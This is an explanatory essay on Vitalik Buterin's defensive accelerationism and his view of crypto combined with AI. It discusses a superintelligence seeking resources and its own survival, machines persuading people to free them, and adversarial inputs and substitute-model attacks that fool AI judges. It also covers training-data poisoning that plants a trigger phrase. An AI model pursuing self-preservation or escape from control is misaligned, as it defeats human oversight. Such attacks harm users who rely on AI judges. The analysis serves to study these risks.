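# Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration (d/acc) and his assessment of crypto combined with AI

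## What defensive acceleration is and the reasoning behind it

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a programme for speeding up inventions that help people protect themselves, especially those that do so without putting a small group in charge. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands primarily for "defensive", but Buterin also uses it for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

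Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain in the world according to *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023). A blockchain is a shared record. Many computers each hold a copy and follow the same rules for adding entries, and no single party can alter existing entries. People mostly use blockchains for money. Ethereum also runs small programs on its record, so strangers can hold an auction or a vote without trusting a company to run it. Much of Buterin's evidence about how groups govern themselves comes from this work.

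Buterin wrote the essay during a dispute over how fast technology should advance. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which praised markets as the engine of progress and attacked those who would slow it. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was winning followers with the similar message that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible. According to the Manifold podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, its founder was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who writes as "Beff Jezos". Then in November the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board existed to check the profit motive if it ever endangered the world. Its members acted on secret information and withheld their reasons, and the staff sided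 with Altman and threatened to quit en masse. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, and he concluded from the OpenAI affair that a well-meant safety body can fail because it is small and closed.

### Why speed matters and direction matters too

Buterin's argument starts from the harm done by delaying technology. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips. The rise that came from better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure is far larger than any of these dips, in rich countries and poor ones. Holding back such progress for ten years out of caution would therefore also have victims, and he thinks regulators undercount them. His examples are the slow approval of covid tests and of vaccines against covid and malaria. As an example of the harm pessimism has done, he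 cites the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, and which helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India.

A chart of averages is good evidence that technology as a whole has been beneficial, but it doesn't show which technologies to choose, so Buterin turns to the environment. London's Great Smog of 1952 was a disaster, and the city's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century, but pollution has since fallen for decades. The smog he encountered in China in 2014 was bad enough to shorten people's lives by an estimated five years or more. By 2020, the air there often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering, and solar power has succeeded. Buterin concludes that new technology often fixes problems caused by the previous generation of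 technology, but only when people set out to fix them. Governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol to restrict chemicals that destroy ozone, and decades of public worry about the climate led engineers, companies and states to work on solar panels and pay for them.

These cases also support approaches other than d/acc. Solar power is a clear example of speeding up a good substitute, but the Montreal Protocol worked through a ban, in which states agreed to phase out a class of chemicals. Someone who wanted to ban dangerous AI research could cite it just as fairly. Buterin does not rule out such a ban, and he accepts government intervention where changes in culture fail.

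### Why AI is the exception

Buterin does not assume that AI will turn out as well as earlier inventions, because he considers it a new type of mind that may overtake the human mind. He compares it with only a few events: humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life itself, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. With so few comparable events, the fact that pessimists were wrong on balance about telephones, aeroplanes and the printing press is weak evidence that they are wrong about AI.

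Buterin sees three dangers, the gravest of which is extinction. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Gathering resources and securing its own survival will help such a system achieve whatever final goal it has, a pattern theorists call instrumental convergence. The Earth holds those resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the system's survival. Developers could try to give the AI a goal of protecting people, but nobody knows how to make that goal hold up in situations the developers did not foresee. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic would leave some to rebuild. Buterin calls this argument speculative but takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and because machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction, on average, at 5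 to 10%. The survey is the weaker support, since being skilled at building models does not make researchers skilled at forecasting how those models will affect the world.

Buterin also considers a future in which the AI is friendly. When he asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably for centuries beside machine Minds. He thinks the Minds run everything in those novels and the humans are pets. He considers the world of *Star Trek*, where the computers take orders from the crew, unstable because civilisations that let machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control, and because the machines might talk their way free. He compares the machines' position to being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and suspects that an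 adult with enough time could persuade the child to sign a paper ending the arrangement.

AI well short of superintelligence could bring about permanent dictatorship. People at the edges of large empires used to keep some freedom because rulers had limited attention and had to delegate to local agents with wills of their own. AI removes that limit on attention. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that the same leverage would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Surveillance already lets a government allow a protest and quietly go after the participants later. Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Robot armies would remove this check, which Buterin credits with preventing nuclear wars, opening the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust.

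The obvious way to reduce the risk of extinction from AI is to let only a few trusted bodies build advanced AI, but that is also the most direct route to the dictatorship Buterin describes. He complains that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it well. d/acc is his attempt to reduce extinction risk without making dictatorship more likely. This conflict matters less to anyone who ranks extinction far above tyranny, since people can recover from a bad government but not from extinction. Buterin's answer is that he thinks a totalitarian regime with enough surveillance might never fall.

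### Defence and free government

Defensive acceleration centres on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack others or to protect oneself. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything done against people's interests that they feel they must react to. He argues that where defence has the advantage, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. His argument relies more on a political claim, that free government survives more easily where defence is easy.

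Buterin draws his evidence from geography. Switzerland gives great power to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has lived through centuries of dangerous neighbours behind its mountains. Mountains also helped the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, stay out of the reach of states. Buterin sees good government on islands too, but bad government on the open Eurasian steppe, where a mounted army could arrive from any side. He suggests that in both Switzerland and the island states, voluntary trade is easy and forced entry is hard.

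To support the political claim, Buterin also has to explain why people cannot simply agree to stop harmful behaviour. He uses Gitcoin Grants, which funds public goods in the Ethereum community by a formula called quadratic funding. Donors give to projects they like, and a central fund tops up their gifts, favouring projects with broad support. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total is proportional to (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². Gifts of $1 each from a hundred people give a project a score of 10,000, while a single gift of $100 gives it a score of 100.

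In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers, whom part of the community thought harmful. The formula let people signal that something was a public good, but not that it was harmful to the public. Buterin remarks that, taken to the extreme, it would fund both sides of a war. For round five he proposed negative contributions, which would let a person pay $1 to reduce what a project received, but many participants hated the idea. He thinks groups can reward good things by vote fairly well but are bad at punishing bad ones. In his view, this is why mob justice is the standard example of decentralised rule going wrong, and why even democratic organisations tend to leave punishment to a central board. One alternative is to tolerate the harm, as free societies do with offensive speech. When the harm is too great to tolerate, defensive technology can reduce the need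 for punishment. A more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people for spreading disease.

Both pieces of evidence give only partial support. Terrain is an imperfect analogy for technology. Mountains stay where they are, but a government can buy the same encryption, air filters and missile shields as its opponents, and usually more of them. Mountains also shelter whoever holds them, including local strongmen, and Afghanistan is as mountainous as Switzerland. Buterin credits the Swiss with excellent political strategy and admits that a distant centre can leave room for local bosses to steal and oppress. The examples make it plausible that defence helps freedom where free institutions already exist, but they are much weaker evidence that defence creates such institutions. Gitcoin is one experiment in one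 unusual community. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can identify a harm and stop it together, but it only partly fits Buterin's pattern because it took diplomats and a treaty rather than an open vote.

Many technologies serve both attack and defence. A missile shield makes its owner safer, but it also makes it less risky for that owner to strike first. A program that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. Buterin accepts that any sorting of technologies into offensive and defensive will be imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, while nuclear power is neutral, and a technology's role can change over time. He compares the difficulty to arguments over what counts as freedom, where unclear cases at the edge do not defeat the principle. In software, though, the unclear cases are central to the field.

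An older idea from effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, handles this better. Differential technology development means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and researchers at the University of Oxford set it out at length in 2022. The order matters because even the same technology can be useful if defenders get it first, as when they have a flaw-finding program a year before attackers do. Buterin calls d/acc a re-branding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values, so a technology must be decentralised as well as defensive. A missile shield controlled by a general staff is defensive but not decentralised, because it protects people while leaving them dependent on the generals. By May 2026 he was also talking about "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin,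 Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses as systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency.

### The four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology. He divides the world of bits into cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence, where agreement is difficult.

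**Physical infrastructure.** Buterin considers resilient supply the most underrated item in this category, ahead of anti-missile systems. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so tools that let people live without long international supply lines would save many lives while helping attackers little. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. It is useful for defence but poorly decentralised, because one company, SpaceX, owns the satellites and can decide who gets a signal.

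**Biology.** Dense cities, air travel and factory farming make pandemics more likely, and laboratories can now synthesise a genetic sequence to order and ship it within five days. An engineered plague is especially worrying because nobody may ever learn who released it, which makes deterrence useless. Buterin proposes making the surroundings hostile to disease, whatever its source, as nineteenth-century engineers beat cholera by cleaning the water. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, pays for such work and requires its projects to be open source. It has backed air filtering and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, along with research on far-UVC, ultraviolet light that damages airborne viruses but barely penetrates human skin. Buterin wants people to be able to take a nasal vaccine at home within a month of an outbreak starting, with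 no need for mandates.

Clean air is the essay's best example of a defensive technology. It works without anyone identifying an attacker, it needs no central authority once the equipment is in place, and a lamp or a filter is hard to turn into a weapon. Vaccine research is less clearly defensive, since knowledge of how a virus escapes immunity could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous one.

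**Cyber defence.** Websites usually keep out spammers and fake accounts by requiring names or blocking whole countries. Zero-knowledge proofs are a less intrusive alternative, because they show that a statement is true, or a computation correct, without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a digital passport contains the holder's details and a signature from the issuing government. The holder's phone can compute a proof that it has details with a valid signature from a given country, and send only the proof. It can add a tag derived from the passport, so that the same passport cannot register twice. The website can then check that the user is a unique citizen of that country without identifying them. By late 2023, Zupass, an application of this kind, had handled tickets and anonymous polls for hundreds of people at Zuzalu, a temporary community, and ticketing for thousands at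 the Ethereum conference Devconnect.

This protection depends on the mathematics behind it. On 6 December 2026, Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, had urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who paid whom. The foundation considered the cryptography behind such privacy applications vulnerable to today's computers, but considered Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. Three days earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had noted in *AI #197* that the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Developers of zero-knowledge applications on Ethereum long had little choice of elliptic curves, because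 until an upgrade in 2025 Ethereum supported only one of the type that many such proofs require (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). Thousands of independent users can therefore depend on the same mathematics, and a flaw in it exposes them all at once.

**Information defence.** Reasonable people agree that a hacker is an attacker. They often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods, so a central fact-checker will look partisan to somebody. Buterin admires Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X) through which users attach corrections to posts and other users rate them. Its algorithm does not simply count votes. It predicts each rating with the formula

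r = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

where μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater tends to be, i(note) is how helpful the note is in general, and the two f values place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement among users. The program looks for the values that best fit the ratings people actually gave. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, the product of the f values accounts for the pattern and i(note) stays low. If both camps like it, only a high i(note) fits the data, and notes with a high i(note) appear under the post. Nobody labels users as left or right; the program infers the line from their ratings.

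The formula rewards agreement across a divide, which often but not always goes with truth. It will pass an error that both camps share and hide a correct note that one camp rejects. Buterin concedes that he has to stretch the word "defence" to cover some of his social tools, since they help well-meaning people reach consensus rather than repel an attacker. More importantly, he concedes that strength in all four domains would still not deal with superintelligent AI, for which he makes separate proposals.

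### d/acc against e/acc

Buterin calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. In 2023, his sharpest complaint about e/acc, apart from AI, was about its enthusiasm for weapons. He wrote that supporting American military technology as a general policy assumes that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future, though such support is easy while the technology defends Ukraine.

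Buterin debated Verdon in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which first aired on 25 March 2026. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, re-released it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). They argued over whether anyone can steer acceleration, and whether slowing AI is realistic or even desirable. According to a second-hand account from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, their core disagreement is that Buterin sees the concentration of power through AI as a danger to civilisation and wants decentralised defences against it, while Verdon thinks broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly.

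Verdon's case for acceleration is stronger than the caricature of it as reckless. Any slowdown needs someone to enforce it. If a regulator licenses advanced AI, the regulator and the companies that already have licences gain power, while everyone else waits. If the capability spreads widely and quickly, no one can control access to it. This argument is close to Buterin's own complaint about small groups with opaque power, but it is used against any attempt to slow AI down.

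Buterin's best reply, from an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is that the balance of power between AIs depends on how they grow. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. For example, suppose two AIs start at capability 1.1 and 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If each one's growth is instead proportional to the square of its capability, as might happen if better AI were also better at improving AI, the leader reaches 110 by the time the follower reaches 10. The leader is then eleven times as strong, which is close to a monopoly. Buterin thinks the worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery that its finder can use at once to reach the next discoveries before anyone else.

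So the dispute is largely empirical. If AI capability grows at a steady rate and spreads quickly, Verdon's remedy works, and d/acc adds caution but slows progress somewhat. If advantages compound, accelerating everyone ends with one actor in control, and the defences have to exist before then. A third possibility suits neither Verdon nor Buterin. Mowshowitz warned in December 2026 that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and that some of them could do frightening damage, especially if American companies' closed models were not well ahead of the rest. On that view, concentration can give defenders time, and they would have had less of it if the best AI had already spread as widely as Verdon wants, or as evenly as Buterin would like.

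## What Buterin says blockchains can and cannot do for AI

Many people who work on blockchains hope the technology can prevent a few companies from controlling AI. For years, when people asked Buterin which combinations of crypto and AI were worth building, he answered that there were a few, but not many. He became more hopeful as language models and cryptography improved, and in January 2024 he published *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, which sorts the possible combinations by the role AI plays.

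Buterin mostly gives lower ratings to uses of AI that depend more on a single model. He gives the "highest viability" to AI as a player in a market or similar mechanism whose rewards ultimately depend on human judgment. He says AI as the user's interface has "high potential, but with risks". He advises developers to "tread very carefully" when AI supplies the rules, as when a program uses a model to settle a dispute. He describes systems whose goal is to create a shared, trusted AI as "longer-term but intriguing".

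### AI as a player

Bots have traded on blockchain exchanges for about a decade, mostly to profit from price differences between them. Buterin is more interested in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if some event happens and its price serves as an estimate of the probability. He has wanted to use such markets in governance since 2014, but few knowledgeable people will spend time on a question with little money at stake. A $50 subsidy would not attract human experts but could attract thousands of AIs that work for less than a dollar an hour, so markets could answer small questions, such as whether a website is a scam. Buterin later called the wider idea "info finance". In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he describes starting from a fact one wants to know and designing a market to reveal it.

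As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day and a human jury costs $10 per post, so judging every post would cost $100,000 a day. Instead, the forum opens a small subsidised market on each post, in which a contract pays $1 if a jury finds that the post breaks the rules. Bots trade the contracts, and the forum hides any post whose contract ends above 50 cents. It then draws 100 posts at random, 1% of the total, and pays juries $1,000 to judge them. The verdicts settle the contracts on those posts, and everyone who traded on the other 9,900 gets their money back.

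Nobody knows which posts the draw will pick, so bots do best to price every post as if a jury would see it. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a bot correctly estimates a 90% chance of a guilty verdict. The bot buys 100 contracts for $60. If the draw picks the post, the contracts pay $90 on average, for a profit of $30. The draw has a 1% chance of picking the post, so assessing it is worth 30 cents to the bot's owner, who comes out ahead if the assessment costs a cent. Owners whose bots predict juries badly lose money and have to improve them or leave.

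The small sample also makes cheating cheap. Suppose a scammer wants to hold the price at 10 cents on a post that juries would condemn 95% of the time. The scammer has to sell to every bot that buys at that price. If the bots buy 1,000 contracts, the scammer collects $100 and, if the post is drawn for a jury check, pays out $950 on average. That is a loss of $850, but a 1% chance of a check reduces the expected loss to $8.50, which is less than many scams earn. Checking 10% of posts would raise the expected loss to $85, but it would also raise the forum's jury bill to $10,000. Letting anyone pay for a verdict is cheaper. The owners of the 1,000 contracts would gain about $850 from a verdict, so they would be willing to pay $10 for one.

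Buterin's later proposals include spot checks, and he still wants people to make the final judgment. In remarks that MEXC reposted, he said any such system has to start from a signal people already trust, realistically a human jury assisted by language models. This approach has two weaknesses. The bots predict what jurors will decide, so a prejudice most jurors share will affect the price of every post. And if jurors rely on the same language models as the bots, a trick that fools the bots may fool the jurors too.

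Prediction markets have grown greatly since the essay, but mostly not in this direction. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled over $44 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*. In February 2026 sports made up about half of the trading on Polymarket and 90% on Kalshi, according to the University of Michigan's *Prediction Markets as "Truth Machines"* (2026). Buterin, an investor in Polymarket, told the industry to build "the next generation of finance, not corposlop". The figures show that people enjoy betting, but they are weak evidence on whether anyone will pay for thousands of tiny markets on spam.

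### AI as the interface

A crypto wallet is the program that holds a user's keys and signs transactions. Signing the wrong transaction can empty an account, and no bank can reverse it. Some wallets already simulate a transaction and show the result before the user signs. Buterin thinks AI could add an explanation in plain language and catch mistakes that take general knowledge to recognize. For example, a language model can detect that a token named BITCOIN trading at $0.045 is not bitcoin. In 2024 he thought an interface consisting only of AI was too risky because it would add its own errors, but he thought using AI alongside an ordinary interface was becoming practical.

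He expects such an assistant to be better at catching honest mistakes than at stopping fraud. If the wallet is open source, a scammer can download it and rewrite the scam until the assistant approves it, before approaching a victim. Buterin thinks a market of competing bots would resist this kind of attack better. Each bot has flaws, but its owner can keep the model secret and keep changing it, because only the rules of the market have to be public.

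### AI as the rules

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. It can check whether a payment arrived by Friday, but not whether a freelancer's logo is good. An AI judge inside the contract could decide that. Organisations that run themselves through smart contracts, known as DAOs, could also ask a model to interpret their written constitutions.

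An AI judge is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model give the answer an attacker wants. If the judge is open, a dishonest freelancer can copy it, test many versions of a bad logo on the copy, and submit one that passes. If the judge is closed, users cannot tell which model ruled on their case or whether its operator has favourites, so relying on it is no better than trusting a company. Cryptographers normally avoid this choice by publishing the method and keeping only a key secret. An AI model has no such key, and publishing its weights gives an attacker everything needed to study it.

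Ari Juels, a computer scientist, co-edited the University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026), a survey of the field by more than two dozen researchers. In the survey's announcement, he describes the mismatch as one between a "hard" technology, crypto, and a "soft" one, AI, and compares joining them carelessly to "soldering Jell-O". Buterin also warns of milder attacks that game AI judges, which he likens to a fraudster "wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy".

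Buterin does not reject AI judges outright, partly because social media companies already use unaccountable ones to decide which posts people see. He suggests that a company could publish a hash of its ranking model, a short fingerprint that changes if the model does, and prove that each ranking came from the model with that hash. The company would keep the model secret for a year, while attackers could still exploit it, then release it so that outsiders could test it for bias. This would improve on current practice, though users would learn of any bias a year late. It would not be enough for a contract holding millions of dollars, which an attacker could empty in an instant.

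### What cryptography can fix, and what it costs

Buterin's partial remedy for the dilemma is to keep the model secret and prove that it ran correctly. The operator publishes a hash of the model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that that model produced it. Users then know that the same model judges everyone, although outsiders have not seen it.

Proving that a neural network produced an answer takes far more computation than producing the answer. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. This part is relatively easy to prove because checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Checking a supposed answer C takes about three million: pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. A wrong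 C will almost certainly fail. Buterin cites a 2013 protocol that proves matrix multiplication with less than four times the computation of the multiplication itself. Between the multiplications, however, the network applies simple non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These are trivial for an ordinary computer but awkward for proof systems, whose arithmetic doesn't naturally distinguish negative numbers from positive ones. Because of these steps, the best systems in early 2024 needed around 200 times as much computation to prove an answer as to produce it. At that rate, an answer that takes ten seconds to compute takes over half an hour to prove on similar hardware.

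Proofs have become much faster since. In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, and reported a speed-up of more than 180 times over earlier systems. But GPT-2 needs only a fraction of a second for the same run, and the largest open-weight models are thousands of times bigger. Proofs for Ethereum's blocks have improved more. Buterin wrote in the 2024 essay that proving one block could take hours. By January 2026, he was saying in a post quoted by Crowdfund Insider that the systems that do this had "blasted through their performance milestones". Processing a block is a different kind of computation from running a language model, so that progress does not carry over directly. For now, proofs suit small models and occasional high-value rulings better than everyday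 use of a leading model.

A proof also leaves the model with its operator. Multi-party computation can divide the model among several servers so that none holds a readable copy. Suppose one of the model's secret numbers is 7. The system splits it into 12 for one server and −5 for another, and neither number alone reveals the 7. To multiply the secret by a public input of 3, the servers compute 36 and −15, which add up to 21, the correct answer. They don't need to communicate to do this. Non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are again harder. If each server applied that step to its own result, they would get 36 and 0, which add up to 36 instead of 21. The servers have to exchange extra messages to handle such steps, which slows the computation.

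Attackers can fool even a well-hidden model. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can train a substitute model on a hidden model's answers, then find inputs that fool the substitute and often the original too. Buterin therefore wants strict limits on who may query the model and how often. His example is Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different human. Its model accepts only images signed by the project's own camera, so an attacker cannot feed it millions of test pictures. Someone might still fool the camera with a physical object.

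These tools don't improve the quality of the model. If someone slipped examples into the training data that taught an AI judge to favour any contract containing a certain phrase, every corrupt ruling would still come with a valid proof, because the committed model did produce it. Publishing the training data would help outsiders find the problem, but it would also help attackers build a substitute model. Buterin suggests that a DAO could decide who supplies data, what evidence must come with it and who may query the model. He concedes that there may be no good way to let everyone contribute data and still keep out poisoned examples. The server operators in a multi-party computation could also collude to reconstruct the model. Someone would also have to make the political decision of who votes in the DAO, since it can't be made with cryptography.

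### AI as the goal

If all of this worked, many parties could run an AI together, and none of them could inspect it or take it over. Buterin's case for such an AI is that people who fear a company's AI is biased against them could rely on it, and that it might allow democratic control of AI systems that whole societies depend on. It could also be safer, because the network could refuse harmful requests and the AI would have a natural kill switch, since it would stop if enough participants stopped running it.

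He presents this as a possibility worth exploring. He calls the plan extremely ambitious, expects that several of its assumptions could fail, and urges particular care where the stakes are high. His caution seems right. The kill switch works only if the participants notice a problem and agree to act, and some of them may be earning money from the AI. Hiding the model from attackers also hides it from researchers who might check it for signs of deception. It is also unclear whether decentralisation improves results such as costs to AI providers or users. The survey found relatively little quantitative work on this question, as the University of Bern announcement notes.

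### Paying for open technology

A year later, Buterin gave crypto a broader role, of which AI is only one part. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), a translated version of his post "d/acc: one year later", he presents crypto users as natural early adopters of defensive technology. They already value decentralisation and like trying new things in groups, which matters because many defences against disease or misinformation work only if a group adopts them. Crypto and defensive technology also need some of the same tools. For example, formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, protects both blockchain wallets and hospital computers.

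He also thinks crypto can help pay for d/acc. D/acc's commitment to avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, since a company cannot charge monopoly prices for a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy. Most leading projects in fields such as vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are therefore proprietary, which Buterin thinks harms public trust and encourages projects to compete on speed. Quadratic funding, the formula behind Gitcoin Grants, was one attempt to solve this funding problem. It tends to become a popularity contest in which visible apps do well and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. Letting a small panel of experts reward projects after they succeed reduces campaigning but favours people who know the panel.

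Deep funding, his more recent proposal, breaks the decision into smaller questions:

1. Organisers draw a graph showing which projects depend on which others.
2. Each juror gets a small random sample of comparisons, such as whether library A or library B contributed more to a given program, and by how much.
3. Anyone may submit an AI model that fills in the weights for the whole graph.
4. The organisers compare the models' answers with the jurors' and combine the models that fit best, giving each a weight.
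5. The combined weights decide how the money is divided.

Suppose $1,000 is available for two libraries that a program uses, A and B, and jurors say that A contributed three times as much as B. A model that gives A 75% and B 25% fits that answer exactly, while one that splits the money evenly fits badly and loses influence. If the first model also fits the jurors' other answers, the weights it assigns help to divide money between thousands of projects that no juror has examined.

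The small questions matter because people answer large ones badly. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether they were saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. A juror with only a few comparisons to make can also spend time on each. But the method has the same weakness as the forum example. A model can learn which projects tend to impress jurors without learning which are valuable, and developers can then tailor their projects to the model.

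The initial pilot allocated $170,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency, to software that Ethereum depends on, and $80,000 in prizes for the best models, according to Gitcoin. Buterin's own funds, Balvi and Kanro, have distributed over $400 million, Gitcoin reports elsewhere, which is more than 1,600 times the pilot's total. So far, d/acc has depended much more on Buterin's judgment than on the mechanisms meant to replace the judgment of a single wealthy donor.

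### The four directions of 2026

In February 2026 Buterin responded to a suggestion that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by objecting to the phrase. He thought it implied doing something that someone else would do two months later anyway, the main difference being who ended up on top. He instead listed four directions for Ethereum and AI. Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* summarises them.

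**Private use of AI.** People would run models on their own computers where they could. When they needed a larger model on someone else's server, they would pay with zero-knowledge proofs, so the provider would know each request was paid for but could not link the requests to each other.

**An economy for AIs.** AI agents would hire and pay one another through Ethereum, put down deposits that they lose if they cheat, and build up reputations. Buterin wants AIs with different owners to be able to work together, because otherwise the easiest way to coordinate many AIs is for one company to own them all. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) notes that software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved. But deposits work only when someone can establish that an agent cheated, and when the quality of work is disputed, this again raises the problem of who should judge it.

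Early cryptographers hoped users would verify all their software and trust nobody, but hardly anyone has the time or skill to read the code. A local AI could audit smart contracts, propose transactions and check them before the user signs.

AI could improve prediction markets, quadratic voting and similar schemes. These require more attention than people can give, and AI could supply much of it.

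The last two directions develop the player and interface roles from 2024, with more confidence in the AI. No direction is devoted to an AI judge that controls money or to a single shared black-box AI. Buterin now prefers many AIs, each working for its own user. The 2024 warning about wallets still applies to this plan, because if millions of people check their transactions with the same open-weight model, a scammer can test scams on it first. Formal verification is a firmer defence where it is available, because a scammer may trick a language model into judging a contract safe but cannot get a false proof past a sound proof checker. The user still depends on the AI to explain what the proof covers, and a contract that matches its specification can still be a bad deal.

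## How Buterin would keep superintelligence from being rushed or monopolised

Buterin addressed superintelligent AI separately in his 2023 essay because better vaccines, cleaner air and safer software would not stop it. He began with the two answers he heard most often, a single world project and a balance of power among many AIs, but doubted both.

### One builder or many

Many people who fear extinction from AI would like one well-governed body to build the most advanced systems while everyone else holds back. One such proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Buterin thinks such a body could easily become a minimal world government if it succeeded.

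His main practical objection is that people don't trust anyone with that much power. In November 2023 he ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see one party monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or see everyone wait ten years for it. He ran them on three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. Delay won all nine, by at least two to one in seven.

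Buterin admits the samples were small and relies on how uniform the results were. But a bias all the voters shared would also produce uniform results. People who follow a co-founder of Ethereum often chose the technology because it avoids central control, so they were likely to reject any monopolist he named. They also had only two options and gave up nothing by choosing delay. The result surprised Buterin. Licensing schemes restrict AI to a few companies, which the voters disliked, so he suggests that an outright ban on the most extreme research might be more popular, especially if governments also required developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

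People who oppose a single project usually want many companies to build many AIs, so that none grows far stronger than the rest. Buterin doubts this approach because of his experience with Ethereum. People who help run the network use programs called clients, which several independent teams write. If most of the network ran the same client, a bug in it could cause errors across the whole network, so the community wanted no client to have more than half. One client, Prysm, once had more than 70%, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked together to reduce it.

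That was an easy case because the clients are free and do the same job, and the operators all wanted the network to survive. AI companies profit from being ahead, so they have much less reason to give up a lead. Still, Prysm's decline shows that people can reverse a dominant position when they care enough. Buterin fears they would not get the chance with AI, because a system that improves itself could pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are stronger than people, nobody could restore the balance. Even a stable balance between superintelligent AIs might leave humans as their pets.

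### Keeping people in the loop

Buterin would rather make people more capable than build minds that act without them. He uses drawing as an example. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction and did the rest, while a tool like Photoshop's generative fill lets an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. The Open Agency Architecture, a proposed design for AI systems, applies a similar idea to planning. It separates the parts that interpret the world, make plans and carry them out, and puts human feedback between them.

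Buterin does not expect hand-held tools to be enough against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. He therefore wants to move on to brain-computer interfaces, which could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading minds to computers. He thinks this path would keep humans in charge of high-level plans and offer AI developers something profitable to build, rather than only a demand to stop.

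Speed is the plan's main weakness. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than its user, it could do nearly three hours' worth of human thinking during a ten-second wait for approval. A faster connection removes the delay in typing and reading, but the person still has to think. Companies that skip the approval will therefore tend to beat those that keep it, which is why Buterin himself calls the world of *Star Trek* unstable. Brain implants also need years of medical trials, and a device that reads from and writes to the brain would give whoever controlled it a new kind of power over the user. Buterin acknowledges this last danger and wants a security-focused open-source movement, rather than private companies, to lead the work.

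### Making someone pay for the damage

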